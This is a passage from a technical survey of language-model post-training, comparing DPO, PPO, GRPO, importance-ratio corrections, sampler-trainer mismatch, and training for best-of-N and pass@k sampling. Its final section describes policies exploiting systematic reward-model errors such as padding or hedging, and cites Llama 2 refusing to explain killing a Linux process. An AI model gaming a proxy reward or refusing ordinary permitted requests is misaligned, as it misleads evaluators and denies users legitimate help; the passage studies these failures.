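The model samples an answer, and training makes that answer more likely if it scored above the baseline b and less likely if it scored below. The baseline is often the average reward for the prompt, and it reduces noise without changing the expected gradient.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this formula as the whole-answer form of REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm. Its log π is the summed log-likelihood of the answer's tokens. SimPO's designers had to choose between the sum and the average, but here the sum follows from how the model samples.

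In the earlier three-answer example, the preferred answer had a probability of 0.40, the rejected answer 0.40, and the answer that appears in no comparison 0.20. Suppose their rewards are 1, 0 and −1, so the average reward is 0.20. If the model has a separate adjustable score for each answer, the policy gradient on these scores is +0.32, −0.08 and −0.24. It lowers the third answer's score three times as much as the rejected answer's, whereas DPO changes only the first two scores because the third answer is in no pair.

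Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that any policy PPO can reach also minimises DPO's loss, but that PPO can't reach every policy that does so. In their example, the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third. A policy can minimise DPO's loss while giving the third answer a probability of 0.9, but the KL penalty in reinforcement learning rules this out.

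Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers doesn't make likelihood rank recorded pairs correctly. In Chen and colleagues' tests, models trained with reinforcement learning ranked them no better than the DPO models did. But the method doesn't depend on that ranking. It shares a weakness with DPO, because a long answer gets a single score that doesn't show which tokens were responsible for it.

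### The same loss, online and offline

*Offline* training, such as basic DPO, uses a fixed dataset of answers, while in *online* training the current policy keeps generating new ones. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using the same IPO loss, so that only the source of the answers differed. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges and relabelled four public datasets. The offline policy trained directly on these labels. The online policy trained on its own new answers, judged by a smaller preference model that had learned from the same labels.

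At equal KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave higher win rates than offline training, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. If anything, the set-up favoured offline training, which was tried with several settings while the online runs used one fixed configuration. The main experiments used policies of only 770 million parameters, but the gap narrowed only slowly as the policies grew to 11 billion.

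The offline policies ranked answers more accurately than the online policies but wrote worse ones. Their reward accuracy on the dataset rose to between 60% and 70%, while the online policies' accuracy stayed just below 50%, no better than guessing. Online training produced better answers without removing the ranking mismatch, which could occur in both versions because both kept the reference model in the loss.

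More varied data explains little of the gap. Tang and colleagues saved all the answers from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. This brought little improvement, except on conversations from Chatbot Arena. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the answers only need to come from a fairly recent version of the policy. Training the starting model on pairs written by the final online policy improved it only slightly, so high-quality answers were not enough either. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better.

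### PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues compared full PPO with DPO and with *iterative DPO*, which repeatedly generates new answers, labels them and trains again. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. The differences were much larger when they trained Code Llama 34B on programming problems. The APPS column gives the share of introductory problems that at least one of five programs solved. For CodeContests, the model generated 1,000 programs per problem, and the researchers checked these on public tests before submitting ten.

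| Method | APPS | CodeContests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned starting model | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 22.4% |

The DPO model had learned to write meaningless fragments of code. Iterative DPO also performed worse than the starting model, so generating new answers was not enough to fix DPO. However, iterative DPO was only partly online on APPS, because the preferred program came from the dataset when the model had failed every attempt at a problem.

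PPO's lead depended on careful engineering. With a small batch and none of the paper's refinements, PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the starting model. Normalising the advantages (the rewards measured against a baseline) raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4%.

In safety training, iterative DPO caught up with PPO on the main measure, the share of safe replies. After four rounds it reached 99.9%, against 99.6% for PPO from the same starting model. But PPO's replies scored far higher for helpfulness on the dataset's own reward model, at 4.47 against −2.96.

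*Tulu 3* (2024) reports a less favourable result for PPO. Its developers ran PPO and DPO on the same prompts, and trained PPO's reward model on DPO's preference data. PPO's average score was similar but slightly lower, and it took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. They had not tuned the reward model and thought that more work could raise PPO's score. DPO was also not a purely offline baseline, because its training data included some of the model's own answers, which had improved results in a separate test.

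### Why two routes to the same optimum end in different places

The advantage of online training is theoretically puzzling because the reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, and the policy's new answers add no human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online training and DPO share an optimum if optimisation is exact and the policy and the reward model can represent the same reward functions.

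They then ran an experiment close to these assumptions, training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO in both conditions. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the original pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of preference data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly helped, so the gain doesn't seem to come from more examples.

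They think this is because judging a summary is easier than writing one. The reward model only has to learn the fairly simple rule behind people's choices, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that scores well under that rule. DPO has to learn the policy directly from the pairs, so it searches a much larger set of policies with the same data. In support, they found that a separate reward model predicted held-out choices better than a policy used as its own reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy also chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

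If this explanation is right, online training should have no advantage when judging an answer is as hard as writing one. For two-word summaries, it gained about 1 point at most. It gained nothing when ROUGE-L replaced the preferences. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. Judging well by this measure requires that person's summary, and anyone who has it can write a good summary by copying it.

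The results of both tests could have other explanations. With two-word answers, the recorded pairs cover much more of what the model might write, so offline training is at less of a disadvantage anyway. And a reward model that predicts ROUGE-L badly would not help under any theory. Still, the experiments make it hard to attribute the whole gain to matching training with generation, because a more accurate reward model could account for much of it.

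### GRPO brings back the division by length

Much recent reinforcement learning uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The original version then averages the loss over each answer's tokens, which adds a division by the answer's length that is not in the policy gradient.

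Suppose every correct answer has an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. Each token of a 100-token answer then gets a weight of 0.01, and each token of a 400-token answer gets 0.0025. Training therefore reinforces short correct answers most strongly and penalizes long wrong answers most weakly. As expected, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training a related method on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

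*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may have contributed to the steady growth in answer length while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. It also finds the same division by length in many open-source versions of PPO, where it contradicts PPO's objective. The paper's correction, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation, which gives some questions more weight than others.

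There is little evidence that the correction makes answers more accurate. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used it to recheck a comparison between learning from correct answers and learning from wrong ones, and the performance trends stayed the same. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes the existing corrections as heuristic and only partly effective. Their clearest benefit is that length no longer reduces the penalty for wrong answers.

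### One ratio per token or one per answer

To save computation, trainers often make several updates with one batch of answers. After the first update, the answers no longer come from the current policy. The usual correction is an *importance ratio*, which is an answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model sampled it. For a whole answer, this is the product of the token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, and that answer would dominate the update.

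GRPO instead gives every token its own ratio, here 1.01. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that this token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the whole-answer objective. The approximation replaces the product of the token ratios with one plus the sum of their small differences from one. If each ratio is 1.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1. If each ratio is 1.01, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation is 11, so it works only while the two policies are close.

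*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that the ratio should be computed for the whole answer because the reward is given to the whole answer. Its method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which normalises for length. It also *clips* whole answers, meaning an answer can stop affecting the update once its ratio leaves a narrow range. Without length normalisation, a few tokens could change the ratio drastically, and answers of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

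GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is less noisy than their full product but still biased. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that only the full product corrects exactly for the change of policy. GSPO also keeps GRPO's length bias, because its gradient divides by the number of tokens, as written out in *HISPO* (2026). *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a successor to GSPO to address the length bias.

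### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Large training systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order their calculations differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which ones the model uses.

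The most literal mismatch between training and generation is a difference between the sampler's probabilities and the trainer's. To isolate it, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities are bit-for-bit identical to the trainer's. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with REINFORCE, once with VeXact and once with the ordinary sampler vLLM. They measured validation reward on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

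With vLLM, validation reward reached 0.293 around step 280 and then fell to 0.067, whereas with VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.534. Removing the mismatch therefore stabilised training and also raised final quality, probably by letting the model keep learning.

Similar failures occurred with GRPO on the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and recurred with other random seeds and a Llama model. VeXact held the training reward near 0.93. When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities for the importance ratio, the reward eventually collapsed to almost zero. Using the sampler's recorded probabilities instead avoided a total collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The gradient improves the trainer's version of the model, but some of that improvement doesn't carry over to the sampler's version. In one check, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update, compared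 with none under VeXact.

Making the trainer and sampler agree exactly slows generation, so most systems correct for the difference instead. They multiply each token's gradient by k, the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. In rare cases the two probabilities differ so much that k can become very large, and the simplest remedy is to cap it. In the VeXact experiments, capping k and also discarding answers with a large total mismatch gave results close to those of exact agreement.

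Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a better cap. If ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for a token, and p is the trainer's probability, then

k − 1 = (1 − p) × (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 1, k is 1.86 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. They found that the spread of ε hardly depends on p, so a fixed cap on k mostly affects tokens with low p. Their method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), caps e^ε instead. With their settings, this limits k to 3.07 at p = 0.1 and to 1.02 at p = 0.99.

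They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K with each method. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, over three training runs. IcePop ignores tokens whose k falls outside a fixed range.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
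| Exact k | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Fixed cap on k | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS beat training without correction by 1.3 to 3.8 points, so importance weighting can raise accuracy even when the uncorrected run doesn't collapse. Its lead over IcePop is less certain, because on Qwen1.5-MoE all but one of the positive thresholds that Yu and colleagues tried for CIS scored below IcePop. Accuracy also depends heavily on the cap. Lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 cut accuracy on that model from 31.4% to 8.9%, far below the result without correction. GSPO helped slightly on two models, but on the third it cancelled the benefit of training.

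The FP16 row tests a change of number format. Many systems store numbers as BF16, which covers a wide range of sizes with low precision. FP16 also uses 16 bits, but covers a narrower range with more precision. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes using FP16 for both sampling and training. *FP8-RL* (2026) summarises the argument as being that BF16's rounding errors build up as the model writes, and that FP16 substantially reduces the disagreement between sampling and training.

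In the table, FP16 added at most 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. This is consistent with its use as a stabiliser, because the uncorrected runs in this comparison had not collapsed. More precise numbers don't guarantee that the sampler and the trainer choose the same subnetworks. A separate fix, routing replay, records the sampler's choices and makes the trainer repeat them.

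### Temperature and top-p after training

Even with identical software, the decoding settings can change after training. The Tülu 3 team sampled at temperature 1 during PPO, while many people use language models at a lower temperature. Yu and colleagues trained on random samples but tested their models with greedy decoding.

Suppose an answer is a single token, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and one wrong answer 0.50. If training moves these to 0.44 and 0.46, plain sampling is right 14 percentage points more often, but greedy decoding still gives the wrong answer every time. Another small step that made the right answer the most probable would make greedy decoding right every time.

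One remedy is to train with the deployment settings. The trainer would then have to compute its gradient from the same adjusted probabilities as the sampler, for example by assigning zero probability to every token that top-p removes. Otherwise the two would again use different probabilities. This remedy doesn't work for greedy decoding, because all the answers in a group would be identical, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Very low temperatures cause a milder form of the same problem.

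None of the experiments above isolates the effect of these settings, so it is unclear whether matching them would improve answers or only slow training. The difference should matter less as training makes a model more certain, because sampling and greedy decoding then produce mostly the same text.

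## Should training change when the model will be sampled many times?

Training should change when the model will be sampled many times, provided that a reliable method picks the final answer. When an automatic checker tests several attempts, models trained for multiple attempts solve more problems than models trained for single answers, though they often do worse when given only one attempt. The evidence for changing training is weaker when a vote or an imperfect scorer picks the answer.

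Suppose that on each attempt, model A has a 90% chance of solving any problem in one half of a test set and no chance on the rest, while model B has a 40% chance on every problem. With one attempt per problem, A gets 45% right on average and B gets 40%. With four attempts and a checker that recognises a correct answer, A solves 50% of the problems and B solves 87%. Extra attempts hardly help A because it usually solves the problems it can solve on the first attempt.

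*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. It equals the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect scorer. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward of single attempts, so it would favour A even if users always got four attempts.

With graded rewards, the best policy can depend on the number of samples even for a single prompt. Suppose one policy always writes answers worth 6, and another writes answers worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the model writes one answer, the first policy is better, because the second averages 5. Under best-of-2 sampling, which keeps the better of two answers, the second policy is better because it averages 7.5, while the first still scores 6.

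### InfAlign turns the procedure into a reward

Balashankar and colleagues write T(π) for the distribution of answers that users see when the deployed system applies its procedure to the policy π. To compare a trained model with the reference model, they apply the procedure to both and check which of the two resulting answers has the higher reward. InfAlign looks for the policy that maximises

win rate of T(π) against T(π_ref) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

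For best-of-N, T(π) has a simple form. Let C(x, y) be the share of the policy's own answers to prompt x that score below y. If no two answers tie, then

best-of-N probability of y = N × π(y | x) × C(x, y)^(N−1)

Best-of-N sampling returns an answer y when one of the N draws is y and the other N − 1 all score lower. Each of the others scores lower with probability C, so y is returned N × C^(N−1) times as often as under plain sampling. With N = 4, an answer at the median score is returned half as often (4 × 0.5³ = 0.5), and one at the 90th percentile is returned 2.9 times as often (4 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.9).

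The paper proves that, for any procedure, ordinary RLHF with a suitably transformed reward solves this problem. The existence of such a reward is less surprising than it sounds. DPO's derivation already implies that almost any policy is the RLHF optimum for some reward, namely its own implicit reward. The more useful result is a formula for it:

transformed reward of y = rate at which the win rate of T(π) rises with π(y | x), measured at the best policy

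This is circular, because computing the reward requires the best policy, which is what the reward is meant to find. Alternating between computing the reward and computing the policy is infeasible for a real language model, which has far too many possible answers.

In the practical version, the reference model first writes 100 answers to each training prompt. A new answer's *calibrated reward* u is the fraction of these that it beats. A fixed function Φ transforms u, and PPO then trains the policy on Φ(u) with the usual KL penalty.

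Calibration makes Φ easy to choose. The reference model's own answers have percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whatever the reward model. For best-of-N, the win rate and the KL divergence therefore depend only on Φ, β and N, so Balashankar and colleagues could compare choices of Φ by calculating both, without training a language model.

### Why exp(10u) suits best-of-4

The slope of Φ at a percentile is how much training gains by moving an answer slightly above it. For best-of-N, the paper's equations give the ideal slope at u as

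N² × F(u)^(N−1) × u^(N−1)

where F(u) is the chance that the trained policy's answer falls below the reference model's percentile u. With N = 1 the slope is 1 everywhere, so the calibrated reward needs no transformation. With N = 4, and a policy still close to the reference model, F(u) is about u and the slope is 16u⁶. The table compares slopes, each as a fraction of its value at the top.

| Percentile u | One sample | Ideal for best-of-4, near the reference model | exp(10u) |
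| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under best-of-4, making a good answer excellent helps much more than making a bad answer mediocre, which helps almost not at all because the procedure will probably discard the answer either way. An exponential function of the percentile u has roughly the right shape to reflect this. As training improves the policy, F(u) falls below u and the ideal curve becomes steeper. In the paper's calculations, exp(10u) gave almost as good a trade-off between win rate and KL divergence as the numerically optimised function. The untransformed percentile and its logarithm, which are optimal or nearly so for single samples, did worse.

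For safety, the worst of N answers can matter most, because an attacker may repeat a harmful request until the model complies. For that case the researchers use a function with the opposite shape, −exp(−10u), which is steepest where u is lowest.

### What InfAlign gained

Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM-2 S, a Google model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a larger model, PaLM-2 M, as the judge, and its choices matched human preferences on 76% to 78% of pairs. The baselines included ordinary PPO, IPO and two methods that train a model to imitate best-of-N in a single sample.

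With N = 4, InfAlign's win rate was up to 3% higher than the best baseline's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation. On harmlessness, the gain for the worst of four answers was up to 5%. These are the largest gaps across a range of KL divergences, so typical gains are smaller.

Part of the gain may come from calibration, which helps even when training isn't matched to the sampling procedure. With single samples, calibrated rewards beat the baselines on both dialogue tasks without any transformation. Comparing transformations gives better evidence that matching helps. On helpfulness, exp(5u) did better for best-of-2 and exp(10u) for best-of-4, as the calculations had predicted. Both transformations also beat the baselines at N = 32, so a developer doesn't need to know N exactly.

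A steep transformation also magnifies errors in the percentile. With 100 reference answers, the typical sampling error at the 95th percentile is about 0.02, which exp(10u) turns into an error of roughly 25% in the reward.

### Training for pass@k

With a checker that marks each attempt right or wrong, one can estimate pass@k and its gradient directly. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) draw n answers to a problem and compute the fraction of all groups of k answers that contain a correct one. A correct answer gets a reward of k/n, and a wrong answer gets k/n times the chance that k − 1 of the others, picked at random, include a correct one.

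For example, with eight answers and k = 4, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.5. A wrong one gets 0.21 if one of the eight is correct and 0.49 if four are. Once the model is likely to solve a problem within four attempts, training therefore does little to make correct answers more common.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a set of competition problems. The rows show the k used for training, and the columns show the number of attempts allowed in the test.

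| Trained for | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | **51.2%** | 51.8% | 53.7% | 55.4% | 56.8% |
| k = 2 | 49.7% | **53.5%** | 55.5% | 57.2% | 58.7% |
| k = 4 | 49.2% | 52.2% | **57.8%** | 58.5% | 59.3% |
| k = 8 | 48.6% | 52.1% | 56.3% | **59.0%** | **61.9%** |

Whenever the number of attempts allowed in the test matched the number one of the models had trained for, that model did best. The same was true of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the gaps are no larger than the reported margins of error of 0.6 to 0.8 points, but the pattern across both sets of results is hard to attribute to chance.

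*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule for credit. An answer's credit is the group's score minus the score the group would have had without that answer. Under pass@k, a correct answer earns credit only if every other answer in the group is wrong. Under majority voting, an answer earns credit only if removing it would change the result of the vote.

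This leaves many groups with no learning signal. A second version subtracts the group's average credit, which reduces noise but slightly changes the objective. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) also uses credit that averages zero, to stabilise training.

The largest gains came from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on CodeContests programming problems. The researchers trained the model for k = 8 and tested it with up to 100 attempts. The PPO row for pass@8 uses the version that subtracts the average.

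| Training | Validation: 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | Test: 1 attempt | 10 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient, single attempts | 24.6% | 32.9% | 38.1% | 26.2% | 35.1% | 39.8% |
| Policy gradient, pass@8 | 21.7% | 42.2% | 54.9% | 20.6% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| PPO, single attempts | 20.0% | 27.5% | 33.5% | 24.9% | 34.6% | 41.1% |
| PPO, pass@8 | 21.6% | 41.7% | 55.8% | 22.6% | 45.1% | 56.3% |

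A gain of 12 to 22 points at 100 attempts is far larger than any gain so far from making DPO's reward agree better with likelihood. But users get it only if their tests can identify a working program among the attempts.

The gains were much weaker elsewhere. On the MATH test set, an 8B model with ordinary training did about as well at four attempts as one with pass@k training, though it fell slightly behind on the training problems. The 70B model already solved about 90% of the MATH training problems within four attempts, which left little to learn. On CodeContests, the 8B model also showed smaller differences between objectives, probably because it rarely solved a problem more than once, and in that case the two objectives reward nearly the same answers.

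### One weight for each procedure

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, derive a common rule for several procedures. Let p be the probability that one attempt is correct and P the probability that the whole procedure succeeds. Their method multiplies the ordinary reinforcement-learning gradient by the rate at which P rises with p:

- For pass@N, the weight is N(1 − p)^(N−1).
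- For a majority vote in which the correct answer needs k votes, it is N × (N−1 choose k−1) × p^(k−1) × (1 − p)^(N−k).
- For best-of-N, it is N times the share of answers with a lower reward, raised to the power N − 1. This is the same factor as in InfAlign's best-of-N formula.

The table shows the first two weights for 16 attempts, with eight votes needed to win. Ordinary training has a weight of 1 throughout.

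| Chance of success on one attempt | Weight for pass@16 | Weight for majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.00005 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.0005 | 3.1 |
| 0.90 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0005 |

Pass@16 training concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, while training for the vote ignores those and concentrates on problems where the correct answer is close to winning. The two procedures therefore need different training even with the same number of attempts. The weight used for the vote is an approximation, because the number of votes the correct answer needs to win depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

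Ousherovitch and Tewari also derived weights for ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers and tested them with Mistral 7B on MATH. Optimizing for 64 attempts raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. In reinforcement learning, optimizing for 16 attempts raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%.

The results for voting are less convincing. Fine-tuning for a 16-answer vote raised accuracy with 16 votes from 23.6% to 25.9%, with standard errors of about 2 points. The same model also had the highest accuracy with 64 votes, at 26.2%, compared with 24.9% for the model trained for 64. In reinforcement learning, the model trained for four votes was more accurate than the one trained for eight when both used 16 votes. Ousherovitch and Tewari note that the gradient can become noisier as the intended number of attempts grows, which may cancel the benefit of matching training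 more closely to generation.

### When a learned scorer picks the answer

Most requests have no automatic checker, so best-of-N needs a learned scorer. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 2B for this case. Their method samples N answers, uses a scorer (which they call a verifier) to pick one, and rewards the policy based on whether that answer is actually correct.

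This raised best-of-32 accuracy on MATH from 26.8% to 30.8%. Versions that used the true answers instead of the verifier raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%, and raised pass@16 on HumanEval, a programming test, from 61.6% to 67.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the HumanEval score to 59.8%.

The starting model wrote at least one correct answer to 60% of the MATH problems, but the verifier picked a correct one for only 26.8%, so choosing a correct answer was a bigger obstacle than generating one. The policy trained on the verifier's scores did best when the verifier picked the answer, but its pass@32 hardly improved. The policies trained with true answers improved more on pass@32 but did less well when the verifier picked.

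However, the first policy's single-attempt accuracy also rose four points, from 22% to 26%. This is as large as its gain at best-of-32, so the training may simply have produced a better model. Balashankar and colleagues object that the method has no KL penalty, which makes it unsuitable when a model must keep its other abilities.

Another obstacle is cost, because matching training to best-of-128 seems to require at least 128 answers to every training prompt. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, estimate the best of many answers from a smaller group. Their method, tail-extrapolated advantage (TEA), takes the top quarter of the rewards and assumes that they follow the upper tail of a normal distribution. The expected best of N is then approximately

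average of the top quarter + c × standard deviation of the top quarter

where c grows slowly with N. The gradient of this estimate gives most weight to answers far above the rest.

They trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with 64 answers per prompt, and reimplemented earlier methods in the same system. The table gives average reward-model scores on 250 new prompts.

| Method | One answer | Best of 128 |
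| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | −1.13 | 12.15 |
| GRPO with normalised rewards | 0.45 | 13.12 |
| Chow and colleagues' best-of-N training | −1.72 | 12.01 |
| Compute-aligned training for best-of-N | −0.80 | 12.48 |
| TEA | 0.58 | 13.72 |

Normalising GRPO's rewards helped more than either earlier method designed for best-of-N. TEA's lead over plain GRPO was 1.7 points with one answer and 1.6 at best-of-128, so most of that gain is not specific to best-of-N. Its lead over normalised GRPO grew from 0.13 points with one answer to 0.59 at best-of-128, and this increase is the part of its gain that a better match between training and generation could explain.

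At best-of-512, TEA did better with a training target of 128 than with a target of 512, which matched the deployment budget. It led GRPO by 1.52 points with the smaller target and 0.46 with the larger one. Li and colleagues attribute this to the noise in extrapolating from 64 answers to 512.

The same reward model guided training and produced these scores, so its errors could inflate them. As a check, the researchers had DeepSeek-v4 Pro compare the selected best-of-128 answers. It preferred TEA's answers to GRPO's in 60.8% of cases and to normalised GRPO's in 54.4%, but the latter is within sampling error of an even split.

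### Why pass@1 can fall

Training for pass@k can harm pass@1, even though a higher p improves both on any single problem. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains that problems share a model's parameters, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Pass@k training gives each problem a weight of k(1 − p)^(k−1), which strongly favours the hard ones.

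Suppose half the problems are easy (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.05). With k = 8, a hard problem gets about seven million times the weight of an easy one. If an update raises p by 1 point on the hard problems and lowers it by 2 points on the easy ones, pass@1 falls by half a point. Pass@8 rises by about 2.7 points, because the model still almost always solves the easy problems within eight attempts.

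Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 and tested it on 500 held-out MATH problems. Over five runs, average pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% and pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is positive when the objectives agree and negative when they conflict, began at 0.03 and ended at −0.25.

In a separate test on two larger models, gradients from hard problems tended to oppose the average pass@1 gradient, while those from easy problems tended to align with it. The test left out problems of intermediate difficulty, so it probably exaggerates the conflict in ordinary training data.

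*POPE* (2026) describes how training on single attempts can also cause interference, by over-optimising for problems the model already solves and making correct answers to harder ones rarer.

A loss in single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) matters because many systems can make only one attempt, or have no reliable checker for some requests. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) calls pass@1 "the deployment metric" and keeps it as the training objective, but changes the updates to preserve the signal from rare correct answers.

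The trade-off doesn't seem inevitable. Walder and Karkhanis report that changing k during training can improve both measures. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) varies how many attempts each training problem gets, which raised pass@1024 on AIME 2025 by up to 13.3 points with similar pass@1. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a new method for training Qwen3-1.7B beat GRPO by 4.1 points at one attempt and 4.5 at 32, though in a single run. GRPO also improved pass@32 over the base model in that experiment, so ordinary training doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

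### Is this the clearest case for matching training to use?

For pass@k with a dependable checker, the improvement comes from matching the training objective to how the model will be sampled. In Walder and Karkhanis's results, the winning method changes with the number of attempts, as the matching hypothesis predicts. A method that was merely better tuned would tend to win at any number of attempts. There is no similar evidence for SimPO, because nobody has shown that its advantage over DPO depends on the decoder.

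Whether training should match repeated sampling depends on how often the deployed system makes several attempts. In the policy-gradient runs on the CodeContests validation problems, training for pass@8 lowered accuracy by 2.9 points at one attempt and raised it by 9.3 at ten. If every request gets either one attempt or ten, that training raises overall accuracy once about a quarter of requests get ten. In Barakat and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell by 2.4 points at one attempt and rose by about 1.7 at eight, so nearly 60% of requests would have to get eight attempts for overall accuracy to rise.

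## What goes wrong when the optimised quantity is only a stand-in for quality?

Matching training to generation makes a model follow its objective more closely, which improves its answers only as long as the objective tracks what people want. When the objective stops tracking that, a closer match makes the answers worse. The largest gains from training for several attempts came on programming problems, where a program that passes good tests usually works. Most requests can be scored only by a reward model or a judge, which measure quality less accurately.

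Suppose a reward model scores an answer at its true quality plus one point for every 100 words of padding. A concise answer of quality 6 scores 6, and an answer of quality 5 with 300 words of padding scores 8. A badly matched method may follow the scores so weakly that the concise answer stays more common, while a perfectly matched method makes the padded answer the usual reply. Removing the ranking mismatch or the decoding mismatch can therefore increase the effects of the proxy gap.

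### Reward model, policy and evaluation

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls the general problem *objective mismatch*. Developers train a reward model, train a policy against it, and then evaluate the policy with benchmarks or judges. Each step has its own numerical target, and people tend to assume that success at one step carries over to the others.

The reward model is trained to predict raters' recorded choices, and it typically matches only 60% to 75% of them on held-out pairs. Part of that shortfall is harmless because it reflects disagreement among raters. If 70% of raters prefer the better answer in every pair, even a perfect reward model agrees with only 70% of the choices. Systematic errors, such as extra credit for hedging or safety warnings, are dangerous because the language model will learn to exploit them during training. The accuracy figure doesn't distinguish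 these errors from rater disagreement.

During policy training, developers usually take a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving. Lambert and Calandra argue that spending extra computation to find stable runs with rising reward makes a mismatch more likely. A reward model can be easy to train against even if its scores don't predict later evaluations. One symptom they list is Llama 2's chat model refusing to explain how to kill a Linux process, as if the question were about killing a living creature.

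DPO merges the reward model with the policy, which simplifies the link between the two but leaves the link between each of them and evaluation unchanged. The same applies to SimPO, whose reward agrees with likelihood but still comes from the recorded choices. *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper without experiments, so evidence for the size of the problem has to come from elsewhere.

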